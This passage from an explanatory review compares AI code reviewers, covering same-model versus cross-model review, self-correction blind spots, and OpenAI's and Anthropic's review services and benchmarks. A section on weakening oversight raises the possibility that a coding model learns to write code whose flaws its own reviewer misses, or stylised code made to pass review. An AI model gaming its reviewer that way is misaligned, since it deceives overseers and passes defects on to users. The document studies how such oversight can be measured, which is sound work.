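The outside reviewer's advantage also depended on the type of error. With the request, GPT-5.4 found 58% of the false statements, while Opus in a fresh session found 48%. For contradictions, the figures were 53% and 37%. For omissions, which the earlier studies found especially hard to detect, they were 21% and 19%, so a stronger outside model hardly helped.

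### Eighty-five errors between two reviewers

Two reviewers with similar scores can still complement each other if they miss different errors. In the first run, the fresh Opus session found 56 of the 150 planted errors. GPT-5.4, also without the original request, found 64. They had 35 in common, so together they found

56 + 64 − 35 = 85

errors, or 56.7%. They both missed the other 65.

If the two had missed errors independently, GPT-5.4 would have found the same share of the 56 errors Opus found as of all 150. The overlap would then have been 56 × 64 ÷ 150, or about 24 errors, and they would have found about 96 errors between them. The actual overlap was larger, probably in part because some errors are easy for any capable reviewer to see. As a result, the pair found about 11 fewer errors than independent reviewers with the same detection rates would have.

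Song compared this with other pairs of reviews. The last two rows cover only the 29 pieces of work for which both GPT-5.4 reviews succeeded.

| Pair of reviews | Planted errors found | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Opus in the same session, plus a second pass | 53 of 150 | 35% |
| Two fresh Opus sessions | 64 of 150 | 43% |
| Opus in the same session, plus GPT-5.4 | 77 of 150 | 51% |
| Fresh Opus session, plus GPT-5.4 | 85 of 150 | 57% |
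| Fresh Opus session, plus GPT-5.4 (29 pieces) | 82 of 145 | 57% |
| Two GPT-5.4 sessions (29 pieces) | 76 of 145 | 52% |

Replacing one of the two fresh Opus reviews with a GPT-5.4 review raised the number of errors found from 64 to 85, a gain of 14 percentage points (95% confidence interval 7 to 22). The gain remained significant after correction. But these figures come from one of the better combinations of runs. Across all combinations, Opus and GPT-5.4 together found 45% to 57% of the errors, while two fresh Opus sessions found 30% to 43%.

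A third reviewer added very little. With Gemini 2.5 Pro's findings included, the total rose from 85 to 87.

Song also measured the overlap between two reviews, meaning the percentage of their combined matched findings that both reviews made. Two fresh Opus sessions overlapped by 52% on average, and a fresh session and a same-session review overlapped by 60%, so there was no clear sign that changing the session changed which errors Opus noticed. A fresh Opus session overlapped by 46% with GPT-5.4 and by 37% with Gemini 2.5 Flash.

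Those lower percentages fit the idea that different models have different blind spots, but they don't prove it. If one reviewer finds 60 errors and the other finds only 30 of those, the overlap is 50%, even though the second reviewer found nothing new.

Giving one model different instructions can also change what it finds. In a small security audit of two C libraries, Song asked three frontier models to review the code as an attacker, a defender and an architect. Reviews by one model in two different roles shared 23% of their findings, and reviews by two models in the same role shared 15%. Song did not check whether any of the findings were real vulnerabilities, so some of the differences may be false alarms.

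### A better reviewer or merely a different one

Adding a GPT-5.4 review caught more errors than adding a second Opus session. This could be because GPT-5.4 is a different model or because it was a better reviewer of this material. Better reviewing could explain the result without any benefit from using a different model, since GPT-5.4 alone found 64 errors in the first run, as many as two fresh Opus sessions together.

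The last two rows of the table compare two GPT-5.4 sessions with one GPT-5.4 session and one Opus session. If using a different model were what mattered, the mixed pair should have done clearly better. It found 82 errors and the GPT-5.4 pair found 76, a gap of 4.1 points with a confidence interval from −2.1 to 10.3, so mixing models may help modestly or not at all. Song concludes that the data do not separate the effect of a model's capability from the effect of using a different model, which seems right.

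Reversing the roles would help to separate the effect of switching models from GPT-5.4's strength as a reviewer. If GPT-5.4 wrote the material and Opus then found more errors that the first review had missed than a second GPT-5.4 review did, GPT-5.4's strength could not explain the gain. Song used only one model to generate the material, so the data don't include this case.

Song checked older data and found no benefit from mixing reviewer models. The data were published verdicts on 649 faulty and 251 correct answers written by GPT-4 and Llama-2-70B. Adding a review by Claude 3 Opus caught 0.5 percentage points more of the faulty answers than adding a second review by the model that wrote them, with a confidence interval from −1.2 to 2.2. This isn't a close replication, because those reviewers date from early 2024 and only gave verdicts on whole answers.

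The results were more favourable to the outside reviewer in a small test on news articles. GPT-5.4 found 77% of 43 factual errors over three reviews, while fresh sessions of the generator found 56%. Gemini 2.5 Flash, another outside model, found 51%. This again suggests that changing the model helps only if the replacement is good at the task, although the sample contains just 12 articles from one source.

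### Withholding the original request

The fresh Opus session saw neither the original request nor the conversation. A reviewer needs the request to tell whether the work does what the user wanted. But a reviewer that has it may focus on checking requirements and miss contradictions that no requirement mentions.

Withholding the request changed F1 by −0.2 points for GPT-5.4, +2.2 for Gemini 2.5 Pro and +3.0 for Gemini 2.5 Flash. Song did not test these differences for significance. Eight of Flash's sessions without the request failed, and its gain drops to 0.9 points if failed sessions count as reviews that found nothing.

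GPT-5.4's average changed very little, but without the request its F1 fell by 7.4 points on code and rose by 10.4 on presentation scripts. Opus scored higher on code in a fresh session without the request (40.7%) than as a subagent with it (34.1%). There were only ten pieces of each kind, so much of this could be chance.

A reviewer also rarely needs to see the user's request to catch Song's planted errors. For example, a function that counts business days should clearly skip Saturdays. None of the five error types covers a function that works correctly but solves the wrong problem, which a reviewer can detect only by knowing what the user asked for. For real code changes, it seems safer to give the reviewer the requirements, even if it doesn't see the conversation.

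The author's own description of a change, however, may claim that the code does something it does not. *(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?* (2026), a test of code-review agents, includes a case from the Selenium project in which a comment and the pull request's description both stated the intended behaviour. The code failed to implement it, but every model endorsed the faulty condition. In a case from Elasticsearch, Claude Opus 5 judged other parts of the file against the defective line itself.

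A fresh session does not protect the reviewer from claims like these when they accompany the code. One precaution is to give the reviewer the user's requirements first and the author's explanation only after it has reported its findings, though Song's experiment did not test this.

### How far to trust the records

Song is the sole author of both preprints, and neither has been peer reviewed. The clearest problem is that the session that ran the Opus reviews transcribed their findings into files, and the raw output no longer exists. For the third same-session run, 92% of the descriptions appeared word for word in the script that wrote the files. Song could not confirm that these were genuine, unedited findings, and excluded the run.

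In *Cross-Context Review*, the fresh session's advantage over the same session is significant only when the suspect run is included, which lowers the same session's F1 from 27.1% to 24.5%. Excluding the run was reasonable, but Song describes the remaining Opus records as unverified, so they may also have faults.

The GPT-5.4 records have a different weakness because the model may have seen the answer files. It ran inside a coding agent that could read files in its working directory, and Song doesn't know which directory that was. None of its findings mention the answer files. This doesn't prove that it never saw them, but it also missed most of the planted errors, which would be strange for a reviewer with the answers.

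The current versions of both preprints claim less than the first version of *Cross-Context Review* did. That version said the fresh session ranked first in all three runs, but it did so only in the run Song used for the statistical tests. The first version also attributed figures to another paper that does not contain them. One fresh session had found 15 errors in the draft, and a later one had found false or incorrect author names in 7 of the draft's 15 references.

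Song published these corrections, which is a reason to take the revised account seriously, but the records are still missing. The experiment is most useful as a source of hypotheses. Its most reliable result is probably that detection rates were low, since even the best pair of reviewers detected only 57% of the planted errors.

### Errors that models correct only in someone else's words

Independent work on self-correction offers a cleaner test of one part of the argument. Tsui (2025), in *Self-Correction Bench*, placed the same error either in a user's message or in the model's own reply and recorded how often the model went on to reach the right answer. The difference is the self-correction blind spot:

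blind spot = 1 − (success rate with the error in its own reply ÷ success rate with the error in the user's message)

A model that recovers from 80% of the errors in a user's message but only 28% of those in its own reply has a blind spot of 65%, the relative drop between the two rates. The blind spot averaged 64.5% across 14 open models that answer without extended reasoning. The errors were the same in both places, so lack of knowledge can't explain the gap.

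However, these errors were not the models' own. When Tsui took mistakes that models had really made and left uncorrected, and presented them as outside input, the models caught only 4.3% to 10.8% of them. These rates are much closer to what a team could expect from moving a review to a new session. In Jin and colleagues' work on medical images, described earlier, models that answered again without seeing their earlier answer also usually repeated the mistake, since removing the conversation doesn't remove a false belief.

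Tsui also did not ask the models to check anything. Adding the word "Wait" after the error reduced the blind spot by 89.3% on average. A programmer who asks for a review in the same conversation may get some of that benefit, because the request also prompts the model to reconsider. This could be one reason Song found so little difference between the two kinds of session.

Extended reasoning seems to have a similar effect. Qwen3-32B reached the right answer in 4.5% of cases with reasoning mode off, 79.3% with "Wait" added and 89.4% with reasoning mode on. Models that reason before answering had a small blind spot or none. Most current frontier models do this, so the 64.5% figure is not an estimate of what they miss.

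External feedback helps in either kind of session. *When Can LLMs Actually Correct Their Own Mistakes?* (2024), a survey of earlier research, concluded that self-correction works on tasks with reliable external feedback. A failing test is feedback of this kind for code, so a same-session reviewer that runs the tests could easily catch more errors than a fresh one that only reads the code.

### Whether a fresh reviewer knows whose work it is

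A fresh session might still favour the model's own work if it recognised the style or if the prompt named the author. Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges*, removed style by having ten models pick 20 story elements from a fixed list of 200. The models then rated their own and one another's selections on a seven-point scale. Without author labels, they showed no general preference for their own selections once the researchers accounted for quality and how strict each judge was.

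Judges rated selections higher when they were labeled as the judge's own, regardless of which model had made them. Judges' own selections averaged 4.92 when labeled "your own selection" and 4.50 when labeled "another language model". Other models' selections received almost exactly the same two scores.

Khullar and colleagues found that stating the author made little difference to ratings of code. The two results may not conflict, because they describe their averages as typically within half a point on a ten-point scale, and the shift in Chae and colleagues' study was only 0.4 points. Story elements also have no correct answer, so Chae and colleagues' study doesn't show that a label would make a reviewer miss a bug. Leaving the author's name out of a review prompt is still sensible, because it has no downside.

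Models seem to be poor at recognising their own code without a label. *Style, Not Self* (2026) attributes what ability they have mostly to surface features. When models judged which of two programs a named model had written, their best accuracy was 82%, on a pair of models whose programs could be told apart 89% of the time by length alone. On two other pairs, every judge did worse than chance. In an older test, *On the Effectiveness of LLM-as-a-judge for Code Generation and Summarization* (2025), GPT-4 overrated its own functions by a negligible amount. A fresh reviewer from the same model is therefore unlikely to approve code because it recognises the author, though it may still share the author's mistakes.

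### When a long session narrows the search

A long conversation can also narrow what a model checks, even if the model has no tendency to defend its work. *When Are Parallel Subagents Effective for Coding?* (2026) observed this in agents building programs to match an existing reference program. After 8.2 hours on one project, GPT-6.1 Sol had settled on syntax highlighting as its remaining task. In the next hour, 52 of its 55 comparisons with the reference program concerned highlighting, although only one of the 173 failing tests did.

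Two fresh sessions started from the same code and read the notes and the manual. In their first hour, one compared 37 features and the other 22. The continued session compared 6. The fresh sessions began passing more tests within half an hour, while the continued session passed no additional tests.

These agents were building software and could run it, so the result doesn't directly apply to a reviewer that reads a finished change. The benefit also varied. On two other projects, the continued session kept improving, and a fresh session's early lead was only about half a point.

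## OpenAI's code reviewer for its own coding model

OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, both writes and reviews code. Trębacz and colleagues trained the reviewer as part of two models, GPT-5-Codex and GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, so the same underlying model does both tasks. The reviewer has to infer what the pull request's author intended, which makes it similar to a fresh session of the generator. But it is also trained specifically for review, and can search the whole repository and run the code.

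### CriticGPT and short Python answers

OpenAI's earlier reviewer, CriticGPT, was a version of GPT-4 trained on human ratings to write critiques of code. In *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, OpenAI tested it on ChatGPT's answers to programming questions, mostly short pieces of Python. One set of answers contained bugs that contractors had planted, usually after checking that an existing reviewer model missed each bug at least once in three attempts. The other set contained ChatGPT's own mistakes, which human raters had already noticed.

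CriticGPT caught more of the planted bugs than human contractors did, although the contractors had a median of five years' experience with Python and spent about fifty minutes on each answer. It also caught more than ChatGPT, which started from the same base model. The researchers estimated that ChatGPT would have needed about 30 times as much pre-training compute to match CriticGPT. This is a rough extrapolation for the kind of bug that CriticGPT had mostly trained on, but it suggests that training a model to review can improve detection as much as a large increase in pre-training compute.

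CriticGPT couldn't open other files, and OpenAI didn't test it on complex bugs spread over many lines. Trębacz, who worked on both CriticGPT and the Codex reviewer, says with colleagues that CriticGPT wasn't suitable for deployment. The Codex reviewer adds extended reasoning, tools, access to the repository, and targets for precision and speed.

### Reading the repository and running the code

Most earlier review systems gave the model only the diff (the lines a change adds and removes), sometimes with a little of the surrounding code, which is the fastest way to review. When OpenAI tried this with GPT-5 on recent changes to popular open-source projects, the model found many serious problems but also raised many false alarms. When GPT-5 also had access to the repository and could run code, it caught more critical problems and raised fewer false alarms.

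Reviewers usually have to trade one of these for the other, but it makes sense that more information would improve both. Suppose a change makes a function return nothing when it can't find a customer. A reviewer that sees only the diff can't tell whether the calling code handles an empty result, so it might object to a change that works or miss a crash. It can avoid both mistakes by reading the calling code. OpenAI added repository access and code execution together, so the comparison doesn't show how much each helped.

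Training for review improved the results further. GPT-5.1-Codex had better precision and recall than GPT-5 even when both had access to the repository, but it is also a newer model, so the review training may not explain all of the difference. CodeRabbit, a company that sells code review, compared GPT-5-Codex with GPT-5 on 25 hard cases. GPT-5-Codex passed 64% of them and GPT-5 passed 60%, a difference of one case. GPT-5-Codex made about 32% fewer comments, with about 35% higher precision. Those figures imply about 8% fewer accurate comments, so the training seems to have helped mainly by reducing inaccurate comments.

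Human judgments of review comments are uncertain. In OpenAI's *Introducing upgrades to Codex* (2025), experienced software engineers rated each comment for correctness and importance. Trębacz said that even experienced engineers find it very hard to judge a comment on code they don't maintain. She had also several times dismissed a comment on her own code, then found after an hour's investigation that the reviewer was right. Some comments counted as false alarms in OpenAI's evaluation may therefore have identified real defects.

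Some of the information a reviewer needs isn't in the code. *Custom Code Review rules for Codex* (Srikanth, 2026) gives the example of an internal notification that OpenAI's own software marks as experimental. Renaming it looks harmless, and the program still compiles, but another OpenAI service listens for the old name and would stop receiving the notification. A team can now write a rule about this in a repository file, and the reviewer will apply it to relevant changes.

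In OpenAI's main test of such rules, the reviewer found 98% of the violations it was supposed to report, compared with 58.3% in the baseline. This gain from written guidance applies only to mistakes that somebody had anticipated. Srikanth also warns that broad instructions can easily create noise. The test included harmless changes, but the published results don't include a false alarm rate.

### When a comment is worth making

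Trębacz and colleagues want the reviewer to comment only when the expected benefit is greater than the expected cost. They express the value of a comment as

P(correct) × C(saved) − C(human verification) − P(incorrect) × C(false alarm)

P(correct) is the probability that the comment is right, and P(incorrect) is the probability that it is wrong. C(saved) is the harm that fixing the defect would prevent. C(human verification) is the effort the programmer makes to check the comment, whether it is right or wrong. C(false alarm) is the further damage from a wrong comment, such as an unnecessary change or a loss of trust in the reviewer.

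If checking a comment takes 10 minutes and a false alarm does harm equivalent to another 20, a comment is worth making when its probability of being right is more than (10 + 20) ÷ (C(saved) + 20), with C(saved) in minutes.

| Problem | Harm prevented | Lowest probability worth a comment |
|---|---|---|
| Defect that would cause an outage | 600 minutes | 5% |
| Ordinary bug | 60 minutes | 38% |
| Misspelled note in the code | 5 minutes | none |

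The misspelling isn't worth a comment even if the reviewer is certain, because checking the comment takes more time than the correction saves. Trębacz and colleagues give a similar example, a typo in a personal research notebook.

Under the formula alone, these numbers mean a reviewer should report a possible outage even if it is 94% sure that nothing is wrong. But if it did this often, nearly all its warnings would be false, and programmers would start to ignore them. This is the main reason Trębacz and colleagues accept a modest loss of recall for higher precision.

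A team can adjust this balance by instructing the reviewer to report anything from only the most critical and certain problems to as many findings as possible. Some of the errors that a deployed reviewer misses are therefore ones that the model suspected but was instructed not to report.

When OpenAI trains a model to write code, it grades the output with automated checks. Unlike the deployed reviewer, these checks can be oversensitive, because no programmer has to read their objections. They can also use extra information about the task instead of inferring what the user wanted. Trębacz and colleagues keep the checks separate from the deployed reviewer. They warn that if one reviewer did both jobs, the generator might learn to write overly cautious or stylised code to pass review.

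### How often programmers act on the comments

By October 2025, the reviewer was handling more than 100,000 pull requests a day from outside OpenAI, and over 80% of the reactions to its comments were positive. It commented on 36% of the pull requests that Codex had written entirely in its cloud service. Authors changed the code in response to 52.7% of all the reviewer's comments, with a rate of 46% for comments on those Codex-written pull requests and 53% for comments on human-written ones.

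If these percentages cover the same set of comments, only about 4% of the comments were on code written entirely by Codex, or at most about 12% after allowing for rounding. The overall figure of 52.7% would then come almost entirely from comments on other code.

A code change doesn't prove that the comment was right. Authors often use Codex to make the change, so they can accept a mistaken comment with little effort. They may also ignore a correct comment because the defect is minor or they plan to fix it later. The gap between 46% and 53% could mean that the reviewer is less accurate on Codex's code, or that people put less work into a change that they didn't write and can discard.

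The larger uncertainty is how many of the Codex-written pull requests that got no comment, 64% of the total, had defects that the reviewer missed. Presumably some did and others were fine, but OpenAI hasn't published an estimate. A reviewer can make useful comments and still miss most defects, as Gemini Code Assist did in Pereira and colleagues' test.

### A small budget finds many known defects

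Trębacz and colleagues also tested how much reasoning a reviewer needs. They collected serious problems in OpenAI's code that an earlier review model had found and that the authors had confirmed. They then had GPT-5.1-Codex review the same changes with different limits on how much it could reason before answering.

The reviewer found a large share of the known problems even when it used only a small fraction of the tokens the generator had used. This supports the view that checking work is easier than producing it, at least for defects that a reviewer can find at all. Trębacz and colleagues suggest that a reviewer may need only one good suspicion and a targeted check to show that a change is wrong.

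But the reviewer found a larger share of the known problems in human-written code than in Codex-written code, and that share fell faster for Codex-written code as the budget shrank. A team that chooses a budget by testing it on human-written code could therefore set it too low for model-written code.

The result fits Zhou and colleagues' finding that strong generators leave fewer obvious errors. A reviewer would then need more reasoning to find the rest. The reviewer may also repeat the generator's mistaken assumptions because it is the same model. OpenAI didn't compare it with an equally capable reviewer from another developer, so the experiment can't separate these explanations. The changes people give to Codex may also differ from those they write themselves.

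Measured recall is probably too high because the test uses defects that an earlier reviewer found. Suppose some code has 100 serious defects, and the earlier reviewer found 60 of them. A new reviewer finds 54 of those 60, but only 10 of the 40 that the earlier one missed. Its measured recall is 90%, but it found only 64% of all the defects. The two reviewers probably miss many of the same defects, since both are OpenAI models. If they also share blind spots with Codex, the overestimate will be largest for Codex-written code.

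Trębacz and colleagues acknowledge that the test includes only known problems and can't show whether new findings are correct. This weakens their claim that a larger budget mostly improves calibration (how well the reviewer's confidence matches its accuracy) and reduces false alarms. Counting false alarms requires someone to judge the new findings, and Trębacz and colleagues don't say how they did this.

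A model's name therefore doesn't fully describe a reviewer. GPT-5.1-Codex with a small budget misses defects that it finds with a large one, and the difference is greater on code that the same model wrote. Settings with similar names can also do different things. Anthropic's *Code Review*, the documentation for its review tools, describes a command for reviewing local changes whose low effort level reports only the findings that the model is most confident in. Higher levels broaden the coverage, so a programmer who raises the effort should expect more findings and possibly more false alarms.

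### Whether oversight is weakening

OpenAI expects the generator and the reviewer to become more capable together because they are one model, but the reviewer may still not keep up with the generator's errors. Trębacz also warned that Codex might learn to write code whose problems its own reviewer misses. OpenAI can't measure this directly, so it compares how often the reviewer usefully flags problems in Codex-written and human-written pull requests. Trębacz and colleagues conclude that the reviewer "remains similarly effective" on both, which suggests to them that oversight is not being meaningfully weakened.

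The published percentages are weak support for that conclusion because they compare two kinds of code over one period, while weakening is a change over time. Even figures from several periods might not show it, because the share of comments that authors act on doesn't depend on how many defects the reviewer overlooks. If OpenAI replaced its generator with one that makes fewer but subtler errors, the reviewer could overlook a larger share of them while authors acted on the same share of its comments.

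| Per 1,000 changes | Older generator | Newer generator |
|---|---|---|
| Serious defects | 200 | 150 |
| Defects the reviewer reports | 120 | 45 |
| Other comments, which authors ignore | 120 | 45 |
| Comments that lead to a change | 50% | 50% |
| Defects missed | 80 | 105 |
| Detection rate | 60% | 30% |

The reviewer's detection rate halves, so more defects reach users even though the newer generator writes better code. Authors still act on half of the comments. They would see fewer comments, but that would also happen if the code had improved and the reviewer had not got worse.

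The budget experiment, the one published test of recall, comes closer to measuring missed defects, and its results are less reassuring. At every budget, the reviewer found fewer of the known problems in Codex-written code than in human-written code. Human-written code may contain errors that are easier to find, so this doesn't show that Codex is evading its reviewer.

OpenAI also says that fewer merged pull requests now need a later bug fix. This measure does include missed defects, but OpenAI gives no figures, and a better coding model would produce the same trend without the reviewer. A stronger test would have experts search a random sample of Codex-written changes that the reviewer had passed without comment. OpenAI could also plant subtle errors in such changes and repeat the test with each new model.

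Trębacz said that some people at OpenAI had begun to rely on the reviewer and might take its approval to mean that code is safe to release. If human reviewers then read less carefully, a fall in the model's detection rate would do more harm. Srikanth reports that weekly pull requests at OpenAI more than doubled between the last quarter of 2025 and July 2026, which leaves people less time for each one. OpenAI still describes Codex as an additional reviewer, not a replacement for human review.

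### Anthropic's figures for Claude

Anthropic sells a similar service, which it introduced in *Bringing Code Review to Claude Code*. Several agents, each looking for a different kind of problem, examine every pull request in the context of the whole repository. A further step checks their findings against the code's behaviour to remove false alarms. A review takes about 20 minutes on average and costs $15 to $25.

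The technology publisher O'Reilly reports that Anthropic's Claude Code team chose high recall for its AI review. The team needed a review it could trust so that engineers could take full responsibility for their own changes, without leaving senior colleagues to check large amounts of AI-written code. OpenAI put precision first because it worried that programmers would ignore a noisy reviewer. Both concerns are reasonable, and the better choice probably depends on how much human review follows.

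By April 2026, when InfoQ (2026) covered the service, Anthropic had used it on most of its own pull requests for several months. The share of pull requests that received substantive comments had risen from 16% to 54%. Reviews may therefore have become more thorough, but these figures don't measure what share of the defects they found.

Anthropic also reports that engineers marked less than 1% of the findings as incorrect. The share that were actually incorrect could be higher, because Anthropic doesn't say how many findings the engineers judged. In the public version, programmers can click a thumbs-up or thumbs-down on each comment, and many probably click neither. If engineers rated 4% of the findings and called a fifth of those wrong, they would have marked only 0.8% of all findings as incorrect. OpenAI's 80% is a share of the reactions it received, so the two figures can't be compared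 to tell which reviewer is more accurate.

Of the pull requests with more than 1,000 changed lines, 84% had findings, and the average was 7.5 per pull request. For those with fewer than 50 changed lines, the figures were 31% and 0.5. The large changes therefore had fewer than 7.5 findings per 1,000 lines, while the small ones had more than 10. Large changes may contain more routine code with little to criticise, but the reviewer may also overlook more when it has more to read, which would give a team that relies on it some reason to keep changes small.

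### Replaying changes that caused incidents

Past incidents are a better test for missed defects, because the defects are known to have mattered and the original reviewers let them through. Datadog, which makes monitoring software, reconstructed pull requests that had contributed to past incidents, had Codex review them, and asked the engineers responsible for each incident whether the comments would have made a difference. OpenAI's *Datadog uses Codex for system-level code review* (2026) reports that the engineers said yes for more than ten incidents, about 22% of those examined. No other tool Datadog tried did as well.

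Anthropic reports a similar exercise in *When AI builds itself* (June 2026). It estimated that an automated Claude review of every change would have caught about a third of the bugs behind past incidents on claude.ai, its chat service.

These results don't show that Claude is the better reviewer. Datadog's figures imply only about 50 incidents, so the true rate for Codex could plausibly be between 13% and 35%. The two companies' incidents and methods also differed. Engineers who already know what went wrong may recognise the problem in a vague comment that they would have dismissed at the time. Neither company reports how many false alarms its reviewer would have raised on harmless changes from the same period.

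Catching a fifth to a third of such bugs would still be valuable, since people had missed all of them. These bugs are probably harder to find than most, so the detection rate for ordinary bugs could be higher. But a team that treated a clean review as proof of safety would have released most of the defects behind these incidents.

The replays are weaker evidence of how well a model reviews its own code. Anthropic says its engineers wrote the code behind the past incidents and that Claude now catches mistakes they missed. But by May 2026 Claude was writing more than 80% of Anthropic's merged code. A detection rate for human mistakes may be too high for code that Claude wrote, as it was for Codex in OpenAI's budget experiment.

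## Reviewer models compared on code with known defects

Replaying past incidents tests one company's reviewer on that company's own failures. To compare several models, researchers need many code changes whose defects they know from another source. They have used human reviewers' comments, later bug reports, stricter tests and planted bugs. The choice of source affects how well the reviewers score, and sometimes which one scores best.

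### Issues that human reviewers raised

*SWE-PRBench* (Kumar, 2026) contains 350 pull requests from 65 open-source projects and uses the human reviewers' comments as the answer key. Eight models reviewed a sample of 100 pull requests. GPT-5.2 then judged whether each model comment matched a human comment, made a different accurate point, or made a false claim about the code.

| Reviewer | Human-raised issues found, diff only | Comments with false claims |
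|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V3 | 31% | 32% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 31% | 35% |
| Mistral Large 3 | 31% | 35% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 30% | 23% |
| Mistral Small | 26% | 25% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 22% | 42% |
| GPT-4o | 22% | 19% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 21% | 35% |

The best model found only 31% of the issues, ten percentage points more than the worst. Replacing GPT-4o-mini with DeepSeek V3 would catch only about an eighth of the issues GPT-4o-mini missed. Kumar doesn't report how many issues all eight models missed, so several models together might find far more than 31%.

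The top four reviewer models were statistically indistinguishable on an overall score that combines detection with the accuracy and usefulness of the comments. They differed more in false claims, which made up 23% of Sonnet's comments and 35% of Haiku's. A team that chose Sonnet over Haiku would catch few extra defects but would waste less time on false claims.

Kumar also tested whether more context helps. The basic prompt contained the diff and a short summary. A second version added related code, and a third also added outlines of the tests. All eight models had a lower overall score with the third version than with the first, although the two Mistral models scored slightly higher with the third than with the second. Scores fell most on issues that depend on the surrounding code, where Sonnet's score dropped from 0.22 to 0.10 when the prompt included the related code. Kumar suggests that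 the extra text drew attention away from the changed lines, and recommends giving reviewers only the diff.

OpenAI found the opposite with its code reviewer, which improved when it had access to the repository. But that reviewer could choose what to read and could run the code. Kumar gave the models a fixed selection of material and limited the whole prompt to between 2,000 and 2,500 tokens. The average pull request in the collection adds 218 lines, which could fill most of that limit. Kumar's result is a reason to be careful about pasting extra material into a prompt, but it is weak evidence about reviewers that can search for what they need.

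The low detection rates also partly reflect what people write in reviews. *(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?* used a language model to sort 8,639 human review threads, after removing very short and rejected comments. Only 865 concerned a bug. The others included remarks on style, naming and tests, and concerns that the author had cleared up. Kumar required comments to be substantive but did not require them to describe a bug, so a model could be good at finding crashes and still lose points for ignoring a naming preference.

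### Bugs that people caught and bugs they missed

An answer key made of review comments also leaves out every bug that reviewers missed. *(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?* measures how much this matters. Its benchmark, CRBugBench, has 500 bugs that human reviewers caught before the change was merged and 500 that people discovered only afterwards. Ten models reviewed the original changes with access to the repository and the ability to run code. They ranked their findings by severity, and a bug counted as found if it was among a model's top five. The table shows seven of the ten models.

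| Reviewer | Bugs people caught: top five | Bugs people missed: top five | Bugs people missed: first finding | Findings per review (bugs people missed) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 80% | 64% | 36% | 6.8 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 70% | 47% | 32% | 2.8 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 66% | 49% | 30% | 3.6 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 65% | 45% | 31% | 3.0 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 64% | 48% | 30% | 3.5 |
| GPT-5 mini | 55% | 33% | 21% | 3.5 |
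| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 43% | 23% | 18% | 3.2 |

All ten models found a smaller share of the bugs that human reviewers had missed than of the bugs those reviewers had caught, with gaps of 15 to 23 percentage points. A benchmark built only from review comments would therefore overestimate how well a model catches the bugs human reviewers miss, which are the ones that most need a second reviewer.

The choice of model mattered much more here than in Kumar's test. Opus 5 missed 36% of the bugs that people had missed, and Haiku 4.5 missed 41 percentage points more. Haiku was among the top four in Kumar's test and had one of the better F1 scores in *From Static to Dynamic*, but it came last of ten here. It was compared with newer models, and it ran without extended reasoning while the others used high or maximum settings. Kumar's single prompt also gave stronger models no chance to explore the repository,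 and a test without tools can make a cheap reviewer look closer to the best than it would be in use.

Part of Opus 5's lead comes from its longer lists. On the bugs that people missed, it beat Opus 4.8 by 4 points when only the first finding counted and by 18 points when the top five counted. Opus 4.8 listed fewer than three findings on average, so it had fewer chances in the top-five comparison. CRBugBench doesn't measure false findings, so it can't show whether most of Opus 5's additional findings were real problems.

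Changing the reasoning effort affected detection as much as changing the model. Raising GPT-5.6 Luna from low to maximum effort increased its detection rate from 36% to 57%, at 23 times the cost. In the main comparison, Luna trailed Opus 5 by 16 points, averaged across both kinds of bug.

The models' performance fell by up to 25.5% on 800 further tasks from two large private repositories. In those repositories, 23% of the bugs were visible in the diff, compared with 46% in the public projects, and this difference explained about a fifth of the drop. The models may also have seen some of the public bugs and their fixes in training, but they couldn't have seen the private code. Teams with large private codebases will probably see results closer to those from the private repositories.

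### Wrong patches that pass the tests

Tests can identify defects without relying on what a reader noticed. Shen, Zhang and Wang (2026), in *How Much Effort Does an AI Code Reviewer Need?*, used 90 patches that coding agents had written for Django, a Python web framework. All 90 passed the tests in SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real software issues, but stronger tests and a later check of every label showed that 55 were wrong and 35 correct.

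Three Claude 5.5 models reviewed every patch at three effort levels. They could read the repository and run their own tests, but had no access to the internet or the official fix.

| Reviewer | Wrong patches accepted: low / medium / high effort | Correct patches rejected: low / medium / high effort |
|---|---|---|
| Opus 5.5 | 67% / 47% / 45% | 6% / 6% / 6% |
| Sonnet 5.5 | 65% / 60% / 49% | 6% / 9% / 9% |
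| Haiku 5.5 | 78% / 64% / 51% | 6% / 20% / 11% |

At high effort, the three models were only 6 points apart, a difference of three patches, and even Opus accepted 45% of the incorrect patches. Haiku improved by 27 points from low to high effort, so in this test a team could gain more by raising the effort than by changing the model.

Shen and colleagues also applied these results to a case where one in six incoming patches is wrong, roughly the share they found among Django patches that pass the usual tests. Without a reviewer, 83.3% of accepted patches would be correct, compared with 91.2% with Opus and 89.7% with Haiku, both at high effort. Choosing Opus over Haiku would therefore add only 1.5 points. All three models come from one developer, so the experiment can't show how much models from different developers would differ.

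Opus had probably seen many of the official fixes in training. When given only the text of an issue and asked to write the fix, it reproduced 67% of the changed lines that the issue didn't mention. This doesn't seem to have given it an unfair advantage as a reviewer. Opus accepted 71% of the wrong patches in reviews where memory of the fix seemed decisive, compared with 46% in the other reviews. It may approve a patch too readily when the patch looks like the fix it remembers. It may also rely on memory mainly when patches are harder to review. Opus itself classified the reviews, and no human checked its classifications.

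### Tests that are too strict or too weak

The stronger tests that Shen and colleagues used come from the official fix, so they may check for behaviour that the issue didn't require. A model that compared the tests with the issues classified 32 of the 55 wrong patches as failing on such behaviour. Some of the reviewers' apparent misses may therefore be reasonable approvals. With those 32 patches removed, none of the three reviewer models showed a statistically clear benefit from high effort, partly because only 23 wrong patches were left.

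Ordinary tests can miss errors in code. For *Rethinking Verification for LLM Code Generation*, Ma, Zhang and colleagues (2025) took model-written solutions that had passed the private tests of LiveCodeBench, a programming benchmark, and submitted them to the programming site LeetCode. LeetCode's judge found errors in 20% of the solutions to medium problems and 40% of those to hard ones.

Weak tests can make a good reviewer look worse than a careless one. Suppose 100 programs pass a benchmark's tests, but 20 of them are wrong. A reviewer rejects 12 of the wrong programs and 4 of the 80 correct ones. Its real false alarm rate is 5%, but the benchmark counts all 16 rejections as false alarms and reports a rate of 16%, compared with 0% for a reviewer that approved everything.

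Running more tests of the same kind doesn't solve this, because similar tests tend to miss the same bugs. If a single test exposes a bug with probability p, and the average correlation between tests is ρ, the detection rate levels off at about

1 − (1 − p)^(1/ρ)

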